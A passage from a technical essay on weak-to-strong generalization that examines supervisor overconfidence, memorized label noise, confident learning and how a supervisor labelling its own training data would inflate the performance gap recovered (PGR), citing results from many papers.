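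Keeping only the labels with 100% confidence removes every mistake on the old examples and discards a tenth of the data. On the new examples, the same cut-off discards 40% of the data, and 42 of the remaining 600 labels are still wrong. No cut-off could reduce the share of wrong labels on the new examples to 1%, because even the supervisor's most confident answers there are wrong 7% of the time.

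### Temperature scaling needs unseen data

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct confidence after training. It divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. People usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples.

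The examples used to fit the temperature $T$ must be new to the supervisor. If the supervisor gets every training example right, lowering $T$ always reduces the loss on those examples, so fitting $T$ to them makes the supervisor even more confident. In the invented case, the supervisor is already calibrated on its old examples, so the best temperature for them is 1, which would not reduce its overconfidence on new examples.

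Suppose there are two classes and the supervisor gives every new example the average confidence of 96%. Correcting this to 85% takes a temperature of $\ln(0.96/0.04)/\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.8. The same temperature would reduce a 99% confidence on old examples to about 92%, although 99% of those answers are right. No single temperature can therefore correct the confidence on both old and new examples in a transfer set.

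Setting aside labelled data for calibration leaves less for training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) omits temperature scaling from its experiments because its training sets are too small to spare a large enough validation set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trains a classifier on labels from a language model and fits temperatures on held-out data. With 5% of the data, there were only 14 held-out examples. The classifier was overconfident at every data size, by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and 6.6 points with all of it. The paper recommends checking calibration on new data similar to what the model will be used on.

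A larger validation set may not be enough either. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on several multiple-choice tasks. Temperature scaling with 80 validation questions reduced the test ECE on one task from 20.5 to 15.4 points. On another task, with 1,000 validation questions, it reduced the ECE only from 9.5 to 7.7.

### Soft labels that are almost hard

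A soft label can contain more information than which class is most likely. If the supervisor labels an unseen photograph "cat 70%, lynx 25%, truck 5%", the student learns that the animal looks somewhat like a lynx and that the picture is hard to classify. If the supervisor had trained on this photograph, it might have given "cat 99.9%" and left 0.1% for all the other classes.

The student's scores change in proportion to the difference between its probabilities and the supervisor's, so a label of 99.9% "cat" has almost the same effect as the hard label "cat". Such labels give little information about which other classes are plausible, though this information is one of the main reasons for using soft labels in distillation. They also look much the same for easy and difficult examples, so the student can't give less weight to the doubtful ones.

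Mislabelled examples make this worse. If someone recorded the cat as a dog and the supervisor memorized the mistake, the soft label may be "dog 99.9%". A supervisor that had not trained on the photograph might have split its probability between the two animals or predicted "cat", and either result would have been a sign that the recorded label was wrong.

Soft labels on new examples can also be too confident, but they usually keep more of this information. In the invented case, the supervisor leaves an average of 4% of the probability for the other classes on new examples and 1% on old ones.

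### Fine-tuned language models

Supervisors aren't always overconfident on new examples. Burns and colleagues report that their weak supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated on examples the supervisors hadn't trained on. These supervisors had trained only briefly, with two passes over the data for the language tasks, five for chess and one for the reward models. This fits Carrell and colleagues' finding that overconfidence set in later in training.

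However, confidence cut-offs were not very useful, even with good calibration. Burns and colleagues tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class with the most confident labels. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were about 70% to 80% accurate. A cut-off also reduces the amount of training data, which may hurt the student more than removing wrong labels helps.

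Other fine-tuned language models are much less well calibrated. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The results on test questions were:

| Task | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small training set | 22.1% | 17.0 points |
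| ARC, challenge questions | 18.9% | 16.4 points |
| WinoGrande, medium training set | 17.7% | 13.8 points |
| OpenBookQA | 12.1% | 9.8 points |
| BoolQ | 10.4% | 8.7 points |
| ARC, easy questions | 8.3% | 7.0 points |

On every task, the ECE is more than three quarters of the error rate, close to the limit that Carrell and colleagues describe for networks that have fully fitted their training data. If all of the ECE comes from overconfidence, the model's average confidence ranged only from about 95% to 99% across tasks, while its accuracy ranged from 78% to 92%. Its confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which tasks it can label well.

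Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the model got 42% of college physics questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 38 points. A different training method, which randomly switches parts of the added weights on and off, reduced the ECE on the first task in the table from 17.0 to 7.8 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

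Wang and colleagues tracked Llama3-8B's accuracy and confidence during fine-tuning. When the training questions covered things the model already knew, its test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Its average confidence ended above 85% on both right and wrong answers. When the training questions were new to the model, accuracy and confidence rose together. Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one task but made it worse on another.

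These results suggest that a language model can become overconfident without memorizing many new facts. Fine-tuning on answers it could already give may be enough, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in them.

Calibration also depends on what a model is trained to do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training GPT-4.1-mini specifically to state its confidence improved its calibration on new questions but hardly changed its accuracy.

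Some uses only require that better answers get higher confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this for translation, question answering and mathematics, using six models and twelve ways of measuring confidence. Fine-tuning made this ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Confidence based on the probabilities of the words in an answer tended to rise with each pass over the training data, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1-8B on reading questions, 45% of the changes from one pass to the next raised confidence in a test answer without improving the answer, and only 8% raised confidence and improved the answer.

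In some of the study's datasets, confidence was also slightly higher for test questions that resembled the training data. A new example can therefore get some of the extra confidence of an old one by being similar to it.

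## Are the mistakes on old examples the same kind as those on new ones?

Mistakes on old and new examples are mostly of different kinds. When a supervisor has fitted its training data well, nearly all its mistakes on those examples are copied from the recorded labels. On new examples, it also makes mistakes because of things it never learned. But errors in the recorded labels often reappear on new examples, at about the same rate.

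### Three kinds of mistake

A supervisor makes a *mistake of ignorance* when it lacks a concept it needs. If it has never learned what hairless cats look like, it may label one "dog". A *memorized recording error* is a wrong label in the dataset that the supervisor learned. A *failure to fit* is a mistake on a training example whose recorded label was right, but which the supervisor didn't learn because it was too small or its training was too short.

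In an invented example, a supervisor trains on 1,000 photographs and then labels both those and 1,000 new ones. Each set has 450 ordinary cats, 50 hairless cats and 500 dogs. In the training set, someone has recorded 50 of the dogs as cats. The supervisor fits all but five of the recorded labels. Its mistakes are in bold:

| True content | Old, labelled "cat" | Old, labelled "dog" | New, labelled "cat" | New, labelled "dog" |
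|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ordinary cats | 445 | **5** | 435 | **15** |
| 50 hairless cats | 50 | 0 | 10 | **40** |
| 500 dogs | **50** | 450 | **50** | 450 |

Of the 55 mistakes on old photographs, 50 are recording errors that the supervisor memorized, and five are labels it failed to fit. None of them shows that the supervisor can't recognise hairless cats, because it memorized the label of every hairless cat it trained on.

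The supervisor makes 105 mistakes on the new photographs. The 55 mislabelled cats are mistakes of ignorance. The 50 mislabelled dogs can't be memorized errors, because the supervisor wasn't trained on labels for those photographs. Training on wrong labels for other photographs gave it a general tendency to label some dogs "cat".

A student could learn from the new photographs that hairless cats are dogs, while the old ones would teach it the opposite.

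### The general rule first, the wrong labels later

If a recorded label is wrong, failing to fit it can leave the supervisor with the right answer. This happens often early in training.

The idea goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that networks can fit random labels, and Arpit and colleagues tested whether networks learn real data the same way. They trained a network for one pass through the data, 100 times, from different starting weights. On real data, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only then memorize the rest.

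*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives a likely reason. Each training example pushes the network's weights in some direction. Correctly labelled examples of dogs push in roughly the same direction, so the network quickly learns to recognise dogs. Mislabelled examples push in inconsistent directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Once the network fits the correctly labelled examples, they hardly change the weights any more, and the wrong labels account for most of the remaining loss.

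In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured both stages on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones and trained a small network for 200 passes. After five passes, the network gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled images, even though it had never seen their correct labels. It began to memorize the wrong labels after about 11 passes and had learned 98% of them by the end.

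| | After 5 passes | After 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recorded labels | 79% | 99% |
| Training images labelled correctly | about 98% | about 80% |
| New images labelled correctly | about 97% | 86% |

(The second row is calculated from their other figures.) After five passes, the network would have given its own training images far more accurate labels than the recorded ones. After 200 passes, it was more accurate on new images than on the training images. Anyone who scored it against the recorded labels would have seen only an improvement, from 79% to 99%.

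Language models can behave in the same way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong sum. Every digit of a wrong sum differed from the corresponding digit of the correct sum, so a model could not get the recorded answer by adding. The researchers scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions. After step 5,000 (roughly 250 passes over the data), it began replacing these correct answers with the wrong ones from its training data. By the end of training, it had memorized almost all the wrong answers.

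The model still did the addition. When Du and colleagues read out a provisional answer partway through the network, it was the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled additions and the memorized wrong digit for only about 10%. By the final layer, the answer was almost always the memorized digit. They also found that later layers overwrote correct answers in a larger model, with half a billion parameters, that they trained from scratch.

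Supervisors usually start from a pretrained model and train for only a few passes, so these experiments don't show when a supervisor would start memorizing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar sequence of fitting, settling and memorization in BERT, a pretrained language model. It also cites evidence that methods that train few weights, such as LoRA, are generally more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

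The order isn't universal. Du and colleagues mention "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training data long before it learns the general rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones early in training, both on modular addition and on MNIST. Their networks used the whole dataset for every update, and they suggest that wrong labels can influence training more per example under this setup. Most training uses small batches instead. Still, a short training run doesn't guarantee that a supervisor has ignored the recording errors.

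### Errors that reappear at the same rate

Nakkiran and Bansal's work on *distributional generalization*, which includes the earlier example of mislabelled dogs, is the main evidence that if a supervisor has memorized wrong labels, it will make similar mistakes on new examples.

In another of their experiments, Nakkiran and Bansal labelled photographs only as "animal" or "object", with no separate label for cats. They relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, then trained a network until it fitted every label. On new photographs, the network labelled roughly 30% of cats as objects and made few such mistakes with other animals.

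Since 70% of the training cats are labelled "animal", a classifier would be right most often by calling every cat an animal. The fitted network instead acts more as if it drew a label at random for each new cat, with the same odds as in the training data.

To state this generally, let $L(x)$ be the group that an example $x$ belongs to, $y$ its recorded label and $f(x)$ the network's label. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that for new examples

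$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx (L(x), y),$$

meaning that the network assigns each label to about the same share of each group as the recorded labels do. The conjecture applies to networks that fit all their training labels, and only to groups that the same kind of network could learn to recognise if trained to do so. A simpler network that couldn't tell cats from dogs did not confine its mistakes to cats.

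They prove a version of this for one-nearest-neighbour, which, as described earlier, copies the label of a similar stored example, right or wrong.

Baygorrea and Gomes's results are consistent with this, although they were studying a different question. They spread the wrong labels evenly over the other nine digits, so a network that reproduced the training labels at the same rates would be right on new images about as often as those labels were.

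| Recorded labels that were right | Best accuracy on new images during training | Accuracy on new images after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 60% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

When every recorded label was wrong, the network learned to avoid the correct digit and got only 0.5% of new images right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

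The rates are similar, but the similarity doesn't extend to individual examples. Nakkiran and Bansal give the case of AlexNet, the image classifier that Burns and colleagues later used as a weak supervisor. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers. But it is wrong about whether a dog is a terrier in about 9% of cases.

We can tell from the recorded labels which training examples a fully fitted supervisor will get wrong, but not which new ones. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the noisy labels beyond what the true digit reveals, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 passes through the training data, the score was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training images. When they gave the test images random wrong labels at the same rate, the score was about 0.03 or less. It had to be near zero because the network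 had never seen those labels.

### Where the similarity breaks down

A model can memorize wrong labels without making the same kind of mistake on new examples. In Du and colleagues' addition task, the final model reproduced nearly all of the wrong sums it had trained on, yet it was almost perfect on new sums. If it had repeated the recording errors at the same rate, it would have got about 5% of the new sums wrong. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting "benign" if fitting the wrong labels does no lasting harm on new data, "tempered" if it leaves a constant extra error however much data there is, and "catastrophic" if the model becomes useless. The addition model's overfitting looks benign, and the digit network's looks tempered.

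*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that some networks that perfectly fit a noisy two-class dataset are tempered. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, their error on new examples is close to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. With 5% wrong labels, that is 9.5%, which is also the nearest-neighbour supervisor's error on new examples when the recorded labels it is compared with are equally noisy. It isn't clear why a network learning addition should avoid this, though an exact rule with no borderline cases may be easier to keep separate from the exceptions.

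Averaging also stops errors from spreading to new examples. Nakkiran and Bansal found that their conjecture fails for random forests and for groups of networks that vote. If each network labels a new cat "object" with a probability of 30%, most of them will usually label it "animal", and the vote will be right. A group of supervisors that vote can therefore produce clean labels on new examples even if each member has memorized every recording error. Stopping training early works too. In their experiments, networks that had not yet fitted the wrong labels did not repeat them on new examples either.

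The conjecture is also of little use for predicting mistakes caused by the supervisor's ignorance. In the invented example, the supervisor labels 10% of the old dogs and 10% of the new ones "cat", as the conjecture predicts. But it labels none of the old hairless cats "dog" and 80% of the new ones. The conjecture gives no reason to expect these two rates to match, because the supervisor can't recognise hairless cats as a group.

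Something similar happens with real data. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on celebrity photographs and looked at blond men, the group with the worst results. With ordinary training, the networks were much more accurate on the photographs of blond men they had trained on than on new ones. Giving this group more weight in training had little effect on the gap.

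They also studied *differentially private* training, which limits how much any single example can change the model. If a parameter $\epsilon$ describes this limit, then on average the share of examples with any given property, such as being a mislabelled cat, differs between old and new data by at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}+1}.$$

An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 guarantees a difference of at most 5 percentage points, but an $\epsilon$ of 1 guarantees only that the difference is at most 46 points. Mistakes on old examples are therefore a fair guide to mistakes on new ones if private training uses a small $\epsilon$. Earlier work found that private training can greatly reduce accuracy for some groups, so the old and new labels may match partly because the old ones have become worse.

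### Finding wrong labels

People often look for recording errors by training a model on the dataset and checking where it disagrees with the recorded labels. In the invented example, this fails on the supervisor's own training examples, because the supervisor agrees with all 50 wrong labels and disagrees only with five correct ones.

Now suppose that each old photograph gets its label from a model that didn't train on it and whose error rates are the same as on new photographs. The model would label 90% of the mislabelled dogs "dog", exposing 45 of the 50 recording errors. Its labels would also differ from 100 correct ones, for 45 dogs, 40 hairless cats and 15 ordinary cats. The search would therefore find most of the recording errors, but they would be mixed with the model's own mistakes.

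*Confident learning* tries to separate the two. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that works with any classifier that gives probabilities:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to label the fourth, and repeat this until every example has out-of-sample probabilities.
2. For each class $j$, take the $n_j$ examples with recorded label $j$ and average the probability $\hat{p}_j$ that the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold:
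$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,:\,\text{recorded as } j}\hat{p}_j(x)$$
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded and chosen class. If the two classes differ, the recorded label is a suspected error. After rescaling to match the number of recorded labels in each class, the counts also estimate how often each kind of error occurs.
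5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples.

The thresholds differ by class because a model can be more confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", and someone has labeled a photograph of a dog "fox". A model that wasn't trained on the photograph gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "fox" 0.1. Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the procedure flags the label.

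If the model had trained on the photograph and memorized its label, it might have given "fox" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01. The thresholds would not help, because they would also have risen to about 0.99. The procedure would count the photograph as a correctly labelled fox and would accept every other error the model had memorized. In the extreme case of one-nearest-neighbour, the procedure would report no errors in the dataset.

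A briefly trained model can be an exception. After five passes through its training set, Baygorrea and Gomes's network predicted a different label for nearly all of the mislabeled examples in that set. But someone who doesn't know how many labels were recorded wrongly may not know when to stop training, and ordinary training accuracy doesn't show when to stop.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 after making 20% of the labels wrong. In one version of the test, it found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples raised accuracy on the test images from 78.4% to 91.1%. They also had people check 500 of the ImageNet labels that a variant of the method flagged. The checkers found a real problem in 58% of cases, such as a wrong label, several objects in one picture or two classes with overlapping meanings. In most of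 the other cases, the model was presumably wrong.

Out-of-sample probabilities can't reveal every recording error either. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the particular image. If the labellers had consistently recorded hairless cats as dogs, the model trained on each set of three parts would learn to do the same. Its labels for the hairless cats in the fourth part would match the recorded ones, and the procedure would flag none of them.

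## What happens to a weak-to-strong experiment if the supervisor labels its own training data?

A supervisor that has memorized its training data passes the recorded labels on to the student, as the nearest-neighbour supervisor did. The student can then come close to the strong ceiling even if its supervisor does poorly on unseen data, so a high PGR no longer shows that a strong model can learn from a weak one.

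### How the original experiments kept the answers out

Burns and colleagues had their supervisors label only held-out language questions and chess puzzles. They did the same with the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which consists of people's comparisons of two answers to the same request. The supervisor trained on half of the comparisons and predicted the preferred answer in the other half.

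For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no examples, each pairing the question with one possible answer, and tried to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a question has one of each, a supervisor trained on the right answer could label the wrong one by elimination, without knowing anything about the subject. Keeping related examples in the same half of the data prevents this.

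In the image experiments, AlexNet labeled ImageNet's validation set, which it had not trained on. This left 40,000 photographs for training the students and 10,000 for testing them, compared with about 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. The students were simple classifiers on top of two vision models that had learned from photographs without labels.

| Student's vision model | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
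|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The better vision model gained more from AlexNet's labels but has the lower PGR, because its ceiling is so much higher.

PGR varied in the other settings. On the language tasks, it was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models, it was usually about 0.1. Using labels from the supervisors' own training data could have hidden all of this variation.

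EleutherAI, which used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, divided its data into four parts:

| Part | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | true | train the supervisor |
| Strong training set | supervisor's | train the student |
| Validation set | supervisor's | decide when to stop training the student |
| Test set | true | score all models |

The validation set has to be new to the supervisor too. Students often improve at first and then get worse as they start to copy their supervisor's mistakes, so the result depends on when training stops. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the point of highest accuracy on the true labels gave a PGR about 0.10 higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. They call this "cheating", because nobody would have the true labels in the situation the experiment is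 meant to imitate. If the supervisor had memorized the validation examples, its labels would be nearly the same as the true ones, and researchers who used them to decide when to stop could cheat without noticing.

### A PGR of 0.97 from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time

In a hypothetical experiment, a supervisor correctly answers 60% of the test questions and 98% of its own training questions. The strong ceiling is 90%. The researchers train one student on the supervisor's labels for its training questions and another on its labels for the same number of new questions.

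| Questions the supervisor labels | Labels that are right | Student's test accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training questions | 98% | 89% | (89 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.97 |
| New questions | 60% | 72% | (72 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.40 |

Both rows use the same models. The first student trained on labels nearly as good as those used for the ceiling, so it had little weak supervision to overcome.

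One might try to correct for this by using 98% as the supervisor's score, since that is how accurate the labels were. The formula then gives

$$\frac{89-98}{90-98} = 1.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{72-98}{90-98} = 3.25.$$

The worse student now has the higher PGR, and a student that only matched its supervisor's 60% would get 4.75. The formula fails because 98% is the supervisor's accuracy on questions it had seen, while the other accuracies are on questions that none of the models had seen. PGR only makes sense if all three accuracies come from the same test set.

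Keeping the 60% doesn't fix the experiment either. Suppose the researchers try other supervisors that also get 98% of their training questions right. The students get nearly the same labels each time and again reach 89%. But PGR is 0.90 with a supervisor that scores 80% on the test, and 0.975 with one that guesses on new questions and scores 50%. The researchers might therefore conclude that the worst supervisor is the best at bringing out what the student knows.

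A partial overlap causes a smaller version of the same problem. If a quarter of the transfer set comes from the supervisor's training data, 69.5% of the labels are right instead of 60%. Researchers can check for overlap by comparing the supervisor's accuracy on the transfer and test sets, which should be about equal if both contain the same kind of questions. This requires true labels for the transfer set, which researchers usually have in such experiments. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point, while a 5% overlap raises it by 1.9 points.

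The size of the distortion depends on how much the supervisor has memorized. Burns and colleagues trained their language supervisors for only two passes over the data. If a supervisor scores 60% on new questions and 63% on the ones it was trained on, reusing its training data might make little difference to PGR.

### Equally accurate labels can give very different students

In-sample labels also contain different mistakes than labels on unseen data. Burns and colleagues ran several experiments that varied only the kind of mistake, keeping the share of wrong labels the same.

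In the first experiment, the supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on the internal features that a medium-sized language model computes for a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while its student could use all of them and so could reproduce any decision the supervisor made. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students did little better than their supervisors and agreed with them more often than the supervisors were right, which means that the students had learned some of the supervisors' mistakes.

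Next, the researchers replaced the supervisors' mistakes with random ones, keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. The students were now much more accurate than the labels they had trained on. Finally, the researchers added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to that of the original supervisor, so the student had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the supervisor's own.

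As a rough calculation, suppose 60% of the labels are right and the student in effect takes a majority vote among 100 similar examples. If the mistakes are random, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If the supervisor instead gets certain types of question wrong every time, all 100 votes on such a question are wrong, and adding more examples doesn't help.

Burns and colleagues then turned to fine-tuned language models. They started with true labels and changed just enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. In different versions, they changed:

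- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which it was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between these versions, as did the speed at which students learned the mistakes. With a real supervisor's labels, a student often improved for a while before it began to copy the mistakes. When the mistakes were on long examples, the student picked them up much faster, since length is an easy rule to learn. With random mistakes, it often kept improving throughout training.

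In the most extreme test, every question came with an added sentence stating whether the weak supervisor considered the answer correct. The student could match its training labels just by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, although the labels had not changed.

### What in-sample labels would probably do

Burns and colleagues didn't test in-sample labels, so the following is an inference from their results.

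If the recorded labels are mostly right and the supervisor has memorized them, the student should end up close to the ceiling, as in the invented experiment. The few mistakes would mostly be recording errors. Students filter out random errors best, so if these errors are random, PGR could stay high even with a fairly large share of wrong labels.

Randomly changing in-sample labels until only 60% are right would recreate the version of the experiment with random mistakes. A student trained on those labels would probably do much better than one trained on a real supervisor's labels with the same accuracy.

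Errors in the recorded labels are different when they follow a pattern, because a student can learn them. PGR might not reveal this, since the ceiling model usually trains on recorded labels from the same source, and the test set uses them too. If the people who made the dataset consistently got one type of question wrong, the student and the ceiling model would both learn the wrong answer, and the test would count it as correct.

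In-sample labels could also lead researchers to reject useful methods. One of Burns and colleagues' best results came from a *confidence loss*, which lets the student hold to its own answer when it disagrees with its supervisor. The student trains toward a mixture of the two:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's current answer}$$

Suppose the supervisor gives a 60% probability that an answer is correct, and the student currently considers it incorrect (0%). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is the average of the two, 30%, so the student keeps its view. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mixing the two predictions this way raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

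With in-sample labels, a student trained in the ordinary way might already have a PGR near 1, leaving little for the confidence loss to improve. The loss could even do harm when the student favors the wrong answer. If the supervisor has memorized the correct answer and gives it 99%, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 still lowers the target for that answer to 49.5%. The $\alpha$ of 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students lowers it to about 25%, so training would push the student toward the wrong answer.

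### Why the theory needs new examples

Mathematical explanations of weak-to-strong learning usually treat the supervisor as already trained and then draw new examples for it to label. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove one of the simplest results. It concerns numerical predictions scored by squared error:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

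The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 4 and the misfit is 1, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats each prediction rule as a point, with squared distance measuring how much two rules disagree on average. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the true rule is also reachable, and any mixture of two reachable rules is reachable too (so the reachable points form a convex set), then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the true rule meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true rule is then at least the squared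 distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the true rule. A linear layer on top of fixed features satisfies the convexity condition.

With a limited number of examples, the result holds approximately, with an error that shrinks as the transfer set grows, if the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the test data. The student's disagreement with its supervisor on the transfer set is then a good estimate of their disagreement in general.

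The misfit between the student and the supervisor's labels is a poor estimate of the student's gain if the supervisor labels examples it has memorized. If the memorized labels are true and plentiful, the student moves toward the true rule instead of the supervisor's general rule. Its error falls to nearly 0, compared with the supervisor's 4, but the misfit on the transfer set also falls to nearly 0. An estimate based on that misfit would predict no improvement when the actual improvement was almost 4. If the supervisor is too simple to overfit, its labels on training and unseen examples follow the same rule, and the problem largely disappears.

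The difference matters because Charikar and colleagues use misfit to choose between students. They trained eight students under different supervisors to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and picked the one with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit. That student also had the lowest true error. If in-sample labels brought every student's misfit close to zero, the rule would pick the student of the most accurate supervisor.

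Other theoretical work also relies on new examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) draws the student's examples independently and has an already trained supervisor label them, and Li and Cai fit their students on a separate sample. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) traces the student's advantage to supervisor mistakes that the student can't fit without making additional errors elsewhere. A supervisor that has memorized its training examples may mislabel hardly any of them, which would leave the student few mistakes to avoid copying.

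In-sample labels can even make the student worse. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a supervisor that fits $n$ true labels exactly but does little better than guessing on new examples. The supervisor then labels a much larger number of new examples, $m$. Under certain conditions, a student trained on these labels becomes almost perfectly accurate, even though it can represent everything the supervisor does and could in principle copy all its mistakes. This happens because each label carries a little information about the true rule, and there are enough labels for the student to learn it.

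Wu and Sahai do not discuss in-sample labels, but the outcome follows from their set-up. If the supervisor labelled its own $n$ training examples, it would return the $n$ true labels. Wu and Sahai show that a strong model trained on only those labels does no better than guessing, under some of the conditions where it succeeds with many poor labels. This result is about idealised linear models with very large numbers of features, but the trade-off between the quality and number of labels is general. In-sample labels can't outnumber the examples that somebody has already labelled, while a supervisor can label as much new data as anyone can collect.

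### Did later studies use in-sample labels?

Several later studies clearly kept the two sets of data apart. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a labelled dataset and a separate unlabelled pool. A small network learns from the labelled dataset to predict when the weak supervisor is right, based on the supervisor's internal state. It then selects the supervisor's most trustworthy labels for the pool, and the student trains on those. This method would work less well if the supervisor had memorized the labelled dataset, because the network would have almost no wrong answers to learn from.

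In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained large image classifiers under weaker ones, in some experiments using only the weaker model's predictions. With ordinary distillation, their accuracy figures correspond to a PGR of 0.48 to 0.84 for five pairs of models on CIFAR-100, and 0.62 for one pair on ImageNet. The main text doesn't specify whether the supervisors had trained on the photographs they labelled, but they may have, because the two models in distillation commonly share training data.

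The PGRs are well below 1, but they don't establish whether the supervisors labeled their own training photographs, because a small supervisor may not have memorized all of them and soft labels affect the student differently from the recorded ones. The accuracy of the supervisors' labels on the transfer set would be more informative. If the MobileNet-V2 supervisor, which gets 66.9% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs right, labeled nearly all of the student's training photographs correctly, those labels would almost certainly be in-sample.

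In EleutherAI's work, trained students relabeled their own training sets, but those students had learned from a supervisor's labels rather than the true ones, so this was a form of self-training.

### AI agents that look for the answers

Wen and colleagues used AI agents as the researchers trying to raise PGR, which put more pressure on the data split than usual. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and checking computer code. Each task had one training set for the supervisor, another for the student, and two test sets. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

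The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, had no access to the true labels of the student's training data or the tests. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. On the chat task, they reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Since the supervisor never labelled its own training data, in-sample labels can't explain the agents' success.

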